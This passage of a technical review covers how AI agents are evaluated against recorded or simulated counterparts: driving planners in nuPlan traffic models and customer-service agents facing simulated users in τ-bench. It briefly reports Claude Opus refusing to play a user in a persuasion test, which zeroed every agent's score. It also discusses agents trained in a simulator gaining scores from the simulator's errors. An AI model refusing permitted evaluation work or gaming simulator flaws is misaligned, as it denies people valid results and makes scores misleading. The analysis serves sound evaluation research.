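For example, suppose staff asked for the order number first in 200 of 1,000 chats, and a new agent always does so but otherwise behaves as staff did. Each of those 200 chats gets a weight of 5, and the other 800 get a weight of 0. The estimate is then the average score of the 200 chats.

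The method has demanding conditions. The main one is overlap, which means that p₀ must sometimes have made every choice that p might make in the same situation. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes that the estimate becomes very unstable when p₀ made one of those choices only rarely. The problem gets worse as interactions get longer. If the agent makes ten choices in a row, each of which staff made half the time, only one chat in 1,024 matches all ten, so a million chats yield fewer than 1,000 useful ones. A 20-second drive with ten decisions a second contains 200 choices. The recordings must also include whatever staff based their choices on. If staff offered refunds mainly to customers who sounded calm, and the recordings leave out tone of voice, refunds will seem to work better than they do.

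If staff never offered a partial refund, reweighting the recordings can't show how customers would respond to one. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that in such cases the data contain no information about the missing region. Common remedies, such as dropping cases without overlap between what staff did and what the agent would do, change the question to one about the cases that remain. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) offers bounds where a single estimate is impossible, assuming that outcomes change only gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose drivers braked only when the car behind was at least 40 m away, and braking at 40 m was safe 95% of the time. If safety changes by at most one percentage point per metre, then braking at 30 m is safe between 85% and 100% of the time. The bound's validity depends on the assumed rate of change, which the recordings can't confirm below 40 m.

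Evaluating one particular agent requires less data than finding the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the data have to cover only the path of the policy being evaluated. Even a very wide range of possible scores is useful, because it shows developers that their recordings cannot support a decision to release the agent.

### Counterparts who adapt

The counterpart's policy cancels out only if it is the same in both cases. This is a reasonable assumption for a counterpart with a fixed response rule, however complicated. For example, a driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the car in front brakes will probably do so whoever is driving that car. But if people change their rule because of the agent, the factor for each recording must also include the ratio of their new probabilities to their old ones, and recordings made before the agent existed can't provide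 the new probabilities.

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments compared possible policies by running them through statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations could, in principle, provide no useful information about the policies' actual effects, even if the models made excellent short-term forecasts. The equations summarise people's decision rules, which depend partly on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations, so they adopt new rules and the old equations stop holding.

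One of Lucas's examples uses a theory in which consumers spend a fixed share of their long-run income, which is a weighted average of what they expect to earn each year. Suppose the share is 90% and each year's income counts 5% less than the previous year's. A single payment of £1,000 now raises long-run income by £50 and spending by £45, while a permanent rise of £1,000 a year raises spending by £900. An equation fitted to a period in which some rises lasted and others did not will predict a figure in between, which will be wrong for both the single payment and the permanent rise.

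Road users could change their rules in much the same way. If pedestrians learn that a certain robotaxi always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it, and recordings of pedestrians among human drivers won't show that habit. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. If he was right, old recordings should be more useful for predicting how people respond to an agent in its first weeks than in its third year.

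### Counterparts who act strategically

A rival in a game or negotiation may go further and look for the reply that hurts the agent most. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove how much data this requires, using a game small enough to fit in a table. The agent chooses a₁ or a₂ and the rival chooses b₁ or b₂ at the same time, and the table shows how much the agent wins from the rival.

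| | Rival plays b₁ | Rival plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Agent plays a₂** | 0 or 1 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

The recordings contain many examples of three combinations but none of a₂ against b₁. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the missing value is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. Both games produce identical recordings, so no method can tell them apart, however much data it has. Whatever strategies a method recommends for the two players, their possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

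The gap matters just as much for evaluating an agent. In the recordings, a₂ always wins 0.75, and an agent that plays it will average 0.75 against a rival who always plays b₂. But a strategic rival will try b₁, and if the missing value is 0, the agent will then win nothing.

For a decision-maker acting alone, data that cover the best policy are enough to learn it. Cui and Du show that in a two-player game of this kind, the data must cover the equilibrium pair and also every case in which one player sticks to the equilibrium and the other does anything else, a condition called unilateral concentration. No weaker condition is enough, but when this one holds, their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium given enough data.

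Recordings of experts are particularly likely to fall short, because experts avoid bad situations. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one player can make a move that leads to a bad position for them if the opponent responds well. Experts never make that move, so their recordings don't show how to respond to it. A program that learns only from the recordings can therefore lose to an opponent who makes it. So a simulated rival built from expert games may be no guide to how real experts would respond when an unusual agent puts them in an unfamiliar position.

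*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that the coverage requirement no longer applies if the learner can ask the experts what they would do in the situations it reaches. For a driving agent, that would mean putting people in a driving simulator with it and recording how they respond. Collecting this new data costs far more than replaying existing recordings.

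## What changes when simulated road users react?

*NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the nuPlan simulator, cites evidence that unreactive cars cause the vast majority of interventions in replay tests, for example by driving into the tested car. Developers can make the cars react, but then they have to decide how. Some use a formula with a handful of settings, and others use a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The same driving system can score very differently depending on which method is used.

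### Keeping a distance by formula

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets each car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

dv/dt = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(AB))

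Without the last term in the brackets, the car would accelerate at up to A until it reached v₀, the speed its driver wants. The last term makes the car brake when the gap s is short compared with the desired gap s*. The desired gap is the distance s₀ that drivers leave in a standing queue, plus the distance they cover in T seconds, plus an allowance that grows with the closing speed. B is a comfortable rate of braking. Treiber and colleagues used 120 km/h for v₀, 1.6 seconds for T, 0.73 m/s² for A and 1.67 m/s² for B.

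Suppose a car doing 15 m/s is 24 m behind one doing 9 m/s, and s₀ is 2 m. The desired gap is 67 m, so the formula makes the car brake at 4.9 m/s², nearly three times the comfortable rate. The car brakes immediately because the formula has no reaction delay.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the nuPlan benchmark uses IDM. Simulated cars start where the recorded ones did, follow the centre of their lane and set their speed with the IDM formula. This reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run longer. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings, because the researchers found their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model. In the *Waymax* simulator (2023), each car keeps to its recorded path and IDM adjusts only its speed.

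Treiber and colleagues wrote the model for single-file traffic, so s measures only the gap to the car in front in the same lane. Suppose an IDM car is doing 15 m/s with the next car 60 m ahead at the same speed. The tested car, also doing 15 m/s in the neighbouring lane, signals and edges across. The IDM car keeps accelerating at 0.6 m/s². When the tested car enters the IDM car's lane 10 m ahead, s drops from 60 m to 10 m and the IDM car suddenly brakes at 4.2 m/s². A human driver might have made room earlier or closed the gap, and a merging test needs to include both responses.

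### Predicting the next half-second

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to traffic in *SMART*. They cut recorded journeys into half-second pieces and grouped similar ones to form a vocabulary of typical movements, such as carrying straight on at a steady speed. They also cut the lanes on the map into pieces up to 5 m long. To choose a car's next movement, the network combines the car's recent movements, the nearby road and the movements of other vehicles within 50 m, whatever lane they are in. It gives every movement in the vocabulary a probability.

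Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_t Σ_i log p_θ(b_t,i | h_t)

where b_t,i is what recorded vehicle i did at step t, and h_t is the history up to then. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to what each driver really did next.

Small errors can build up during a simulation until a car leaves the road. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced some recorded movements with similar ones during training, so that the network learned to carry on from slightly wrong positions.

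The network can learn to make room for a merging car if drivers in the recordings usually did so. It also works on streets it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on nuPlan's four cities scored 0.72 for realism on Waymo's recordings, compared with 0.76 for one trained on those recordings. But the training data contain only human driving, so the network has to extrapolate when it responds to a manoeuvre that no person would make.

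### Thirteen planners in three kinds of traffic

nuPlan tests planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path once other software has worked out where everything is. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds. The score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort, and a serious failure, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the road, reduces it to zero.

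Hagedorn and colleagues trained a small version of SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios and let it control the other cars. Every half second, the model chose each car's next movement from 1,024 possibilities. The researchers had it always choose the most probable one so that repeated runs would be identical. This makes the traffic less varied than the model's predictions. If the model gives a driver a 70% chance of making room and a 30% chance of closing the gap, the simulated driver will always make room.

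Their 14 "planners" are 13 driving programs and the recorded human driver, whose path the simulator replays. The main test, Val14, has 1,090 scenarios of 14 types. A harder one, Test14-hard, has 280 scenarios, chosen because a leading planner, PDM-Closed, did badly in them. The last test has 30 lane changes in recorded scenes to which the designers added cars, with ten lane changes at each of three traffic densities.

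| Score out of 100 | Val14: replay | Val14: IDM | Val14: SMART | Hard: IDM | Hard: SMART | Dense lane changes: IDM | Dense lane changes: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 | – | – |
| IDM planner | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 | 48 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 | 16 | 27 |
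| PlanTF | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 | 74 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | 73 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 | 61 | 0 |
| CaRL | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 66 | 29 |

The IDM planner drives the tested car with the same formula as the traffic. PDM-Closed tries several paths near the centre of the lane in its own simulation and takes the best. PLUTO, Diffusion Planner, PlanTF and PlanCNN learned by imitating people, and PLUTO also uses some added rules. CaRL learned by trial and error.

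On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, by between two and eight points. The purely imitation-trained planners lost 5.2 points on average and the two rule-based ones lost 2.0. On the hard scenarios, the imitation-trained planners lost less, averaging 2.8 points against 4.5 for the rule-based ones. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules make a planner more stable in simple traffic but work poorly in complicated negotiation. Two rule-based planners are weak evidence for this, especially since the IDM planner lost seven points on the hard scenarios and PDM-Closed lost only two.

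Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that IDM distorts rankings, but on Val14 it changed them only slightly. CaRL moved from a three-way tie for first place to a one-point lead, and two weak planners swapped places. Most of the error was common to all the planners, so it cancelled out when they were compared.

The lane changes in dense traffic altered the rankings much more. DTPP, a planner that combines learning with rules, fell from second to ninth as its score dropped from 73 to 24. The simple IDM planner rose from fourth to first despite losing ten points. There was often no safe gap, and the rule-based planners tended to stay in their lane, while most of the learned ones attempted a maneuver and failed. In one scene, CaRL changed lanes abruptly inside a junction and collided with a car whose driver had no warning. PlanCNN's score fell especially sharply, from 56 in light SMART traffic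 to 12 in medium and 0 in dense traffic.

With only ten scenarios at each density, a few collisions can move a score by tens of points. CaRL's scores in IDM traffic were 63, 38 and 66 as density rose, which suggests that chance played a large part. SMART may also have simulated traffic less realistically in these scenes, since the added cars made them unlike the recordings it was trained on. Hagedorn and colleagues say its cars still behaved realistically, but they report no separate measurement for these scenes.

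### A human driver who cannot adapt

The recorded human driver scored 94 among replayed cars, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars. The simulator repeats the human's path whatever the other cars do, so the human cannot react to them, just as replayed traffic could not react to the car being tested. The lower scores therefore do not mean that people drive badly in reactive traffic.

Suppose the recorded driver followed a van through a junction. In the simulation, the van may slow down for another simulated car. The recorded driver then continues at the original speed and hits the van from behind, although a real person would have braked.

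Results in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) support this explanation. When IDM traffic replaced replayed traffic, the recorded human driver's score fell from 93.5 to 80.3. The collision part of the score fell by the same 13.2 points, from 98.8 to 85.6, while the share of the route completed stayed at 99.0. So CaRL's score of 90 in traffic where the recorded human scores 76 doesn't show that it drives better than people.

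### Traffic that always gives way

Hagedorn and colleagues found that when SMART replaced IDM, the learned planners' scores fell most on time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, which depend heavily on what other drivers do. Scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit, which depend much less on other drivers, hardly changed.

Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) tend to leave large gaps and yield early, and they brake as hard as the formula requires for anyone who enters their lane. A planner that forces its way in can therefore make quick progress while the car behind brakes to avoid a crash. On a real road, the driver behind might react slowly or refuse to give way.

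In lane changes, turns and pick-up areas, the more lifelike SMART traffic lowered planners' scores less than elsewhere, or even raised them, because SMART cars respond to vehicles beside them. The worst combination was the IDM planner in IDM traffic. Neither the planner nor the surrounding cars consider the next lane, so a car can appear in front without warning and cause a collision or an emergency stop. In some types of scenario, SMART traffic raised this planner's score by up to 12%. Many planners may interact with other vehicles better than their scores in IDM traffic suggest.

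IDM traffic also leaves some skills untested. In one simulation, a SMART car turned right and stopped at the side of the road, and CaRL steered around it. The corresponding IDM car did not stop there, so CaRL did not have to steer around it.

### Training in the test's own traffic

Training an agent in simulated traffic raises its score there, whether by improving its real driving or by increasing the evaluation error, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. If two agents would do equally well among people, training favours the one that gains more from the simulator's mistakes, and testing in the same traffic counts that gain as skill.

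CaRL is the planner in the table most exposed to this problem, because it trained in nuPlan with IDM cars. Jaeger and colleagues rewarded it mainly for completing its route and ended the run after a collision. If it had learned to depend on how IDM cars behave, its score should have fallen sharply in SMART traffic. It lost only three points on Val14 and on the hard scenarios and stayed in first place, so most of its skill seems genuine, at least when measured with SMART. But it lost 37 points in dense lane changes, where relying on other cars to brake would matter most.

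The traffic used in training can also affect whether an agent learns to drive at all. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier driving system whose only rewards were penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In reactive traffic, the best policy under those rewards would be to never move. The system learned to drive only because it also imitated people and because replayed cars, which don't react, crash into a car that stands still.

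A planner can also share the traffic's assumptions without any training. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) notes that IDM both controls nuPlan's traffic and serves as one of its baseline planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. In their tests, the IDM planner scored 73 among replayed cars and 76 among IDM cars, while two learned planners each lost a point. But a planner that only drives straight, slowing if over the speed limit, gained more, from 32 to 37. So the IDM planner's gain may come from traffic that gets out of the way rather than from shared assumptions.

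Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL in SMART traffic next. This would probably make it better at dense lane changes, but its SMART score would no longer be an independent check. Developers who train in one kind of traffic need to keep another for testing.

### A second learned model gives a different answer

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones. Theirs use diffusion, a method that starts from random paths and gradually refines them into plausible ones, and they update ten times a second. To save computing time and keep the traffic stable, only the cars that matter most to the tested car react. The others replay their recordings. For each car i, the researchers calculate

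I_i = w_d · exp(−d_i/d₀) + w_v · |v_i|/v_max + w_h · (1 − |cos θ_i|)

where d_i is its distance from the tested car, v_i its relative speed, v_max the largest relative speed in the scene and θ_i the angle between the two cars' directions. The constant d₀ sets how quickly distance reduces a car's importance, and the weights w set how much each term counts. The cars with the highest values react. A fast car crossing the tested car's path scores highly on all three terms. A car alongside, travelling in the same direction at the same speed, scores only for being close, although it may be the very car that has to make room for a merge.

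Peng and colleagues found that most learned planners did better in this traffic than among IDM cars. On randomly chosen scenarios, PlanTF rose from 79 to 85 and Diffusion Planner from 83 to 88. SMART traffic had lowered both planners' scores by five points on Val14, so Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing with IDM overstates how well learned planners drive. Peng and colleagues conclude that it understates this.

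The two studies used different scenarios, but the replayed cars may explain more of the disagreement. The recorded human driver scored 76 among IDM cars and 94 in nuPlan-R, the same as in pure replay on Val14. Because the human's path was fixed, most of the traffic must have moved much as it did in the recording for the score to be that high. Such traffic also suits planners that imitate people and stay close to the recorded path. In nuPlan-R, PlanTF scored 85 and Diffusion Planner 88, close to their replay scores of 85 and 90 on Val14. Peng and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from cars that react and how much from cars that replay.

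The studies agree that PDM-Closed scores lower when IDM traffic is replaced. With SMART, its score fell by four points on Val14 and two on the hard scenarios. In nuPlan-R, it fell by one point on random scenarios and eight on hard ones. Peng and colleagues also counted how often a planner did reasonably well on every core measure at once. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed did so 47% of the time and PlanTF 67%. IDM traffic probably did inflate PDM-Closed's scores, since two quite different traffic models both lowered them.

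### Responding to a car outside the model's control

Developers usually evaluate a learned traffic model while it controls every car, but in a planner test the planner controls one of them. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by running each traffic model twice in 4,393 scenes from Waymo's recordings. The model controlled every car in the first run and all but one in the second, where the remaining car repeated its recorded path. The paper counted the model as confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second run, whether or not the score included the replayed car.

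In one scene, a model called TrafficBots sent a car through a junction with another car close behind. The recorded driver had stopped when the light turned yellow. When the simulator repeated that stop, the car behind didn't react and drove into the first car. A planner trained in this traffic would learn that stopping at yellow lights leads to collisions.

TrafficBots was confused in 16.7% of scenes and GUMP, another learned model, in 35.6%, even though GUMP scored higher for realism when it controlled every road user (0.70 compared with 0.66). SMART was confused in only 0.6%. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's lower rate to its training. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in simulations where they controlled every car, so they could depend on the other cars cooperating. SMART was trained on recorded histories, without controlling any of the cars.

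The researchers found a partial remedy, which they call control dropout. During training, they gave each car a 10% chance of following its recording, so TrafficBots had to deal with cars it did not control. Its confusion rate fell to 7.2%, while its realism score hardly changed.

This test can expose a bad traffic model, but passing it does not show that the model is good. The car outside the model's control only repeats what a person did, which is the behaviour SMART handles best, while an untried planner may behave quite differently. Pure replay would also pass perfectly, since replayed cars move identically in both runs, so a low confusion rate does not show that the cars react at all.

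### From recorded traffic to real roads

Hagedorn and colleagues say that SMART narrows the sim-to-real gap, citing its cars' resemblance to recorded ones. Over eight seconds, SMART cars averaged 0.75 m from the recorded paths, compared with 9.60 m for IDM cars. SMART also scored 0.76 on Waymo's realism measure, which compares the statistics of simulated and recorded driving, while IDM scored 0.62. That comparison uses published results on Waymo's data, not the version of SMART that Hagedorn and colleagues built into nuPlan. SMART's lead was smaller for interactions between vehicles (0.80 to 0.72) than for following the road as people do (0.86 to 0.56).

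To measure the sim-to-real gap, researchers would need to know how the same planners perform on real roads. Neither Hagedorn and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report road trials, and Jaeger and colleagues leave CaRL's transfer to real cars to future work. Resemblance to recordings cannot replace such trials. By their developers' measures, both SMART and nuPlan-R traffic are more realistic than IDM, yet one lowers PlanTF's score by five points and the other raises it by six. Unless the different scenarios explain these opposite effects, at least one of the two traffic models has moved the score in the wrong direction.

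## How well do simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated customers are much easier to check against reality than simulated traffic. A person can talk to the same agent through the same chat window, whereas testing on a real road takes a car, a safety driver and a lot of time. In 2026, two teams published studies comparing simulated customers with people, both using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

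### How τ-bench works

Each task involves a customer, an agent and a database. The customer, normally a language model, gets written instructions on who they are, what they want and often what they will settle for. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to work out the customer's goal from the conversation. It has the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records, such as orders or flight bookings.

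When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the task's designers consider correct. The agent succeeds only if the two match exactly and its messages included any facts the customer asked for, such as a refund amount. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Researchers can easily replace the simulated customer with a person, since the agent, the tools and the grading stay the same. But the grading is so strict that an agent fails the task if it finds a sensible solution the designers didn't think of.

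### People in the customer's place

In the study described earlier, Zhou and colleagues had three different people in the United States attempt each task. The agent always ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The researchers then repeated the tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose models.

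The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so in 1.0%. Politeness markers such as "please" or "sorry" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The models also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. GPT-4o returned the air purifier in three turns, while the person took eight.

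People and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the agent made a mistake. In one airline task about a trip between New York and Chicago, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person answered "No" and then, twice, "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking number and asked the agent to add three bags to a trip between Seattle and Dallas instead. Across all messages, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% and people in 8.4%. These figures come from matching words and phrases, so some of the changes may not have been reactions to mistakes.

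Some differences between simulated and human users did not make the agent's job easier. As the simulated user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. For example, while trying to exchange a luggage set for a red one, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck".

### The User-Sim Index

To compare the 31 models, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

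USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D₁ to D₄ show how closely the simulated customers matched people in their style of communication, the way they shared information, their clarifying questions and their reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of short messages. If a measure has the value M for the model and H for people, it scores

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

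which is 100 when the two are equal. On this formula, GPT-4o scores about 7 for short messages and about 48 for politeness.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its success rate with real ones. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, took the gap between the two rates in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Eval measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent matched people's, based on a survey after each conversation.

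The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with the others, so even groups of people don't match each other perfectly. More capable models tended to score higher within OpenAI's GPT series, but not elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

A simulator with a high index can still give the agent an inaccurate score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was only 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the lowest of the 31 models and matched the figure for people. DeepSeek's was 0.119. Calibration error counts for only a sixth of the index, so even a large error lowers the index little. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error of 0.339 means that the agent's success rate was off by 34 percentage points on average, yet this took less than six points off its index. Zhou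 and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately. Developers who mainly want to know how often their agent will succeed should look first at the outcomes.

The behavioural scores can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulator to approve broken work, then used an adapted version of the index to score groups of conversations from the original and faulty versions. The original scored better in only about 55% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

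Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On the 50 tasks tested, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and displays of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This test of one prompt doesn't rule out that better instructions could work, but it shows that fixing one habit can make others worse.

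Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to act like users or sound more human, and the agent did worse with all four than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Another, HumanLike-7B, had an index of 59.8, compared with 69.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model it was built from. A simulator may therefore lower an agent's score because it is bad at playing a customer.

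### Which simulator, and which people?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer between two tests could mistake the 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent. In one test in *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus refused to play a user whom the agent was supposed to persuade, so every agent scored zero regardless of ability.

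Seshadri and colleagues then tested the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five simulated attempts, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

That small difference hides larger ones between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, but one of the two groups had only 22 members. The study can't separate the effects of dialect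 and race, because the researchers recruited participants by both. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and differences between countries were not statistically significant.

With the same simulated customers, the agent's average success rate was almost identical to its rate with white American participants, but more than ten percentage points higher than its rate with Black American participants. Even for the white participants, the averages matched partly because errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. The calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for white participants and 20.3 for Black participants.

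Adjusting the simulator reduced these errors for some groups but increased them for others. When the researchers told it to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants but rose for white American and Nigerian ones. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyan participants increased their error by 8.6 points. The conversations contained no obvious linguistic or cultural differences to explain this.

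Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. Chance probably explains part of this gap, because the researchers chose these tasks based on the agent failing five times in a row with simulated customers. An agent whose real success rate with simulated customers is 30% on a task will still do that about 17% of the time. When the researchers repeated the simulation with the less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

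### Whose mistake was it?

An agent can fail a τ-bench task because the customer made a mistake. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A team that studied only failures with simulated customers would therefore focus on the agent's errors in carrying out requests and might overlook its trouble with people who misunderstand a question or leave something out.

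However, the experiment itself may have caused some of the human mistakes. The participants acted out someone else's shopping problem from a sheet of instructions, and could forget the second item on it more easily than someone who really wants to exchange a garden hose. But real customers may be angrier, because their own money is at stake. The human success rates in both studies are therefore estimates of J(p, c*) with their own errors.

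Zhou and colleagues' participants may also have been unusually cooperative. The researchers kept only conversations that passed a language model's check for problems such as participants ignoring the instructions or inventing details. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. If the rejected participants were also less cooperative, the gap between people and simulators is larger than the study suggests.

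The automatic marking is another source of doubt. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Some of these disagreements don't indicate a marking error, such as when an agent correctly refuses a request the policy forbids. The same marking applied to people and simulators, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But a person who improvises and accepts a different solution can be satisfied and still lower the agent's score, and a model that follows its instructions to the letter will do this less often.

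Simulated customers also can't replace people in rating the agent. As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

### Simulators built from real conversations

Chatbots learn to be helpful, clear and complete, but users often are none of these. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore used about 344,000 real exchanges between people and ChatGPT to train UserLM-8B to predict what the person would write next. The model also received a one-line summary of what the person wanted, and it learned when to end the conversation, which ordinary models playing users rarely do.

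UserLM wrote much more naturally than GPT-4o playing a user. A program for detecting AI text gave UserLM's messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 maths and coding problems for simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They call the lower score more realistic, but the study didn't test real users on these tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with them. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements that weren't in the task. GPT-4o may therefore have lost some points on problems that no assistant could have solved from what it was told. Another reason for caution is that UserLM's index in Zhou and colleagues' study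 was 62.0, lower than that of most ordinary models.

*HumanLM*, by Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), aims to reproduce what people mean more than how they write. Before replying, the model writes down the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating. During training, another language model rewards it when these notes fit what the real user wrote. The researchers asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their own reply with three simulated ones. They rated 55.9% of HumanLM's replies as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. This evidence comes directly from people, but it covers only single replies to posts on personal problems. In customer service, the version trained on such posts had the lowest index of all 31 simulators, 46.9.

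*RealUserSim* leaves the language model unchanged and gives it one of 7,275 profiles of real people's behaviour, drawn from recorded chats. The profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones from 24.2% to 45.3% across five aspects of behaviour, and lowered agents' success on τ-bench by a little over 3% on average. The paper also describes models exaggerating handwritten instructions to unnatural extremes, which fits what happened to GPT-5-mini's uncertainty.

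*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 109 coding tasks from recorded sessions between programmers and AI assistants. Each simulated programmer has a summary of what the real one wanted and what prompted each of their later messages. After every turn by the agent being evaluated, the simulated programmer either stays silent or sends a message, such as a correction or a new requirement. If the real programmer complained about a missing test, the simulated one complains only if the new agent also leaves out the test. This avoids the mismatched replies that occur when evaluators replay a fixed conversation.

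Four people compared these simulated sessions with the real ones and tried to pick out the real programmer. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the simulated sessions look convincing, but the study didn't test whether agents score the same with real programmers. The 109 tasks also represent less than 1% of the recorded sessions. The researchers kept only sessions with clear goals and results they could check, so programmers who don't yet know what they want are largely missing.

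*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several of these methods on both counts, using 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. The methods that sounded most human were not consistently the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures. The paper's own method, CUE, converts a real conversation into a list of numbers describing how the person behaved, then turns those numbers into instructions for an ordinary language model. It reproduced success rates and types of failure better than the other methods that assign the simulator a persona. In one version of the test, CUE starts from the same conversation whose result it is meant to reproduce. Its training discourages it from encoding the task and the outcome, but can't guarantee that it won't. A second version avoids this problem by inventing new users.

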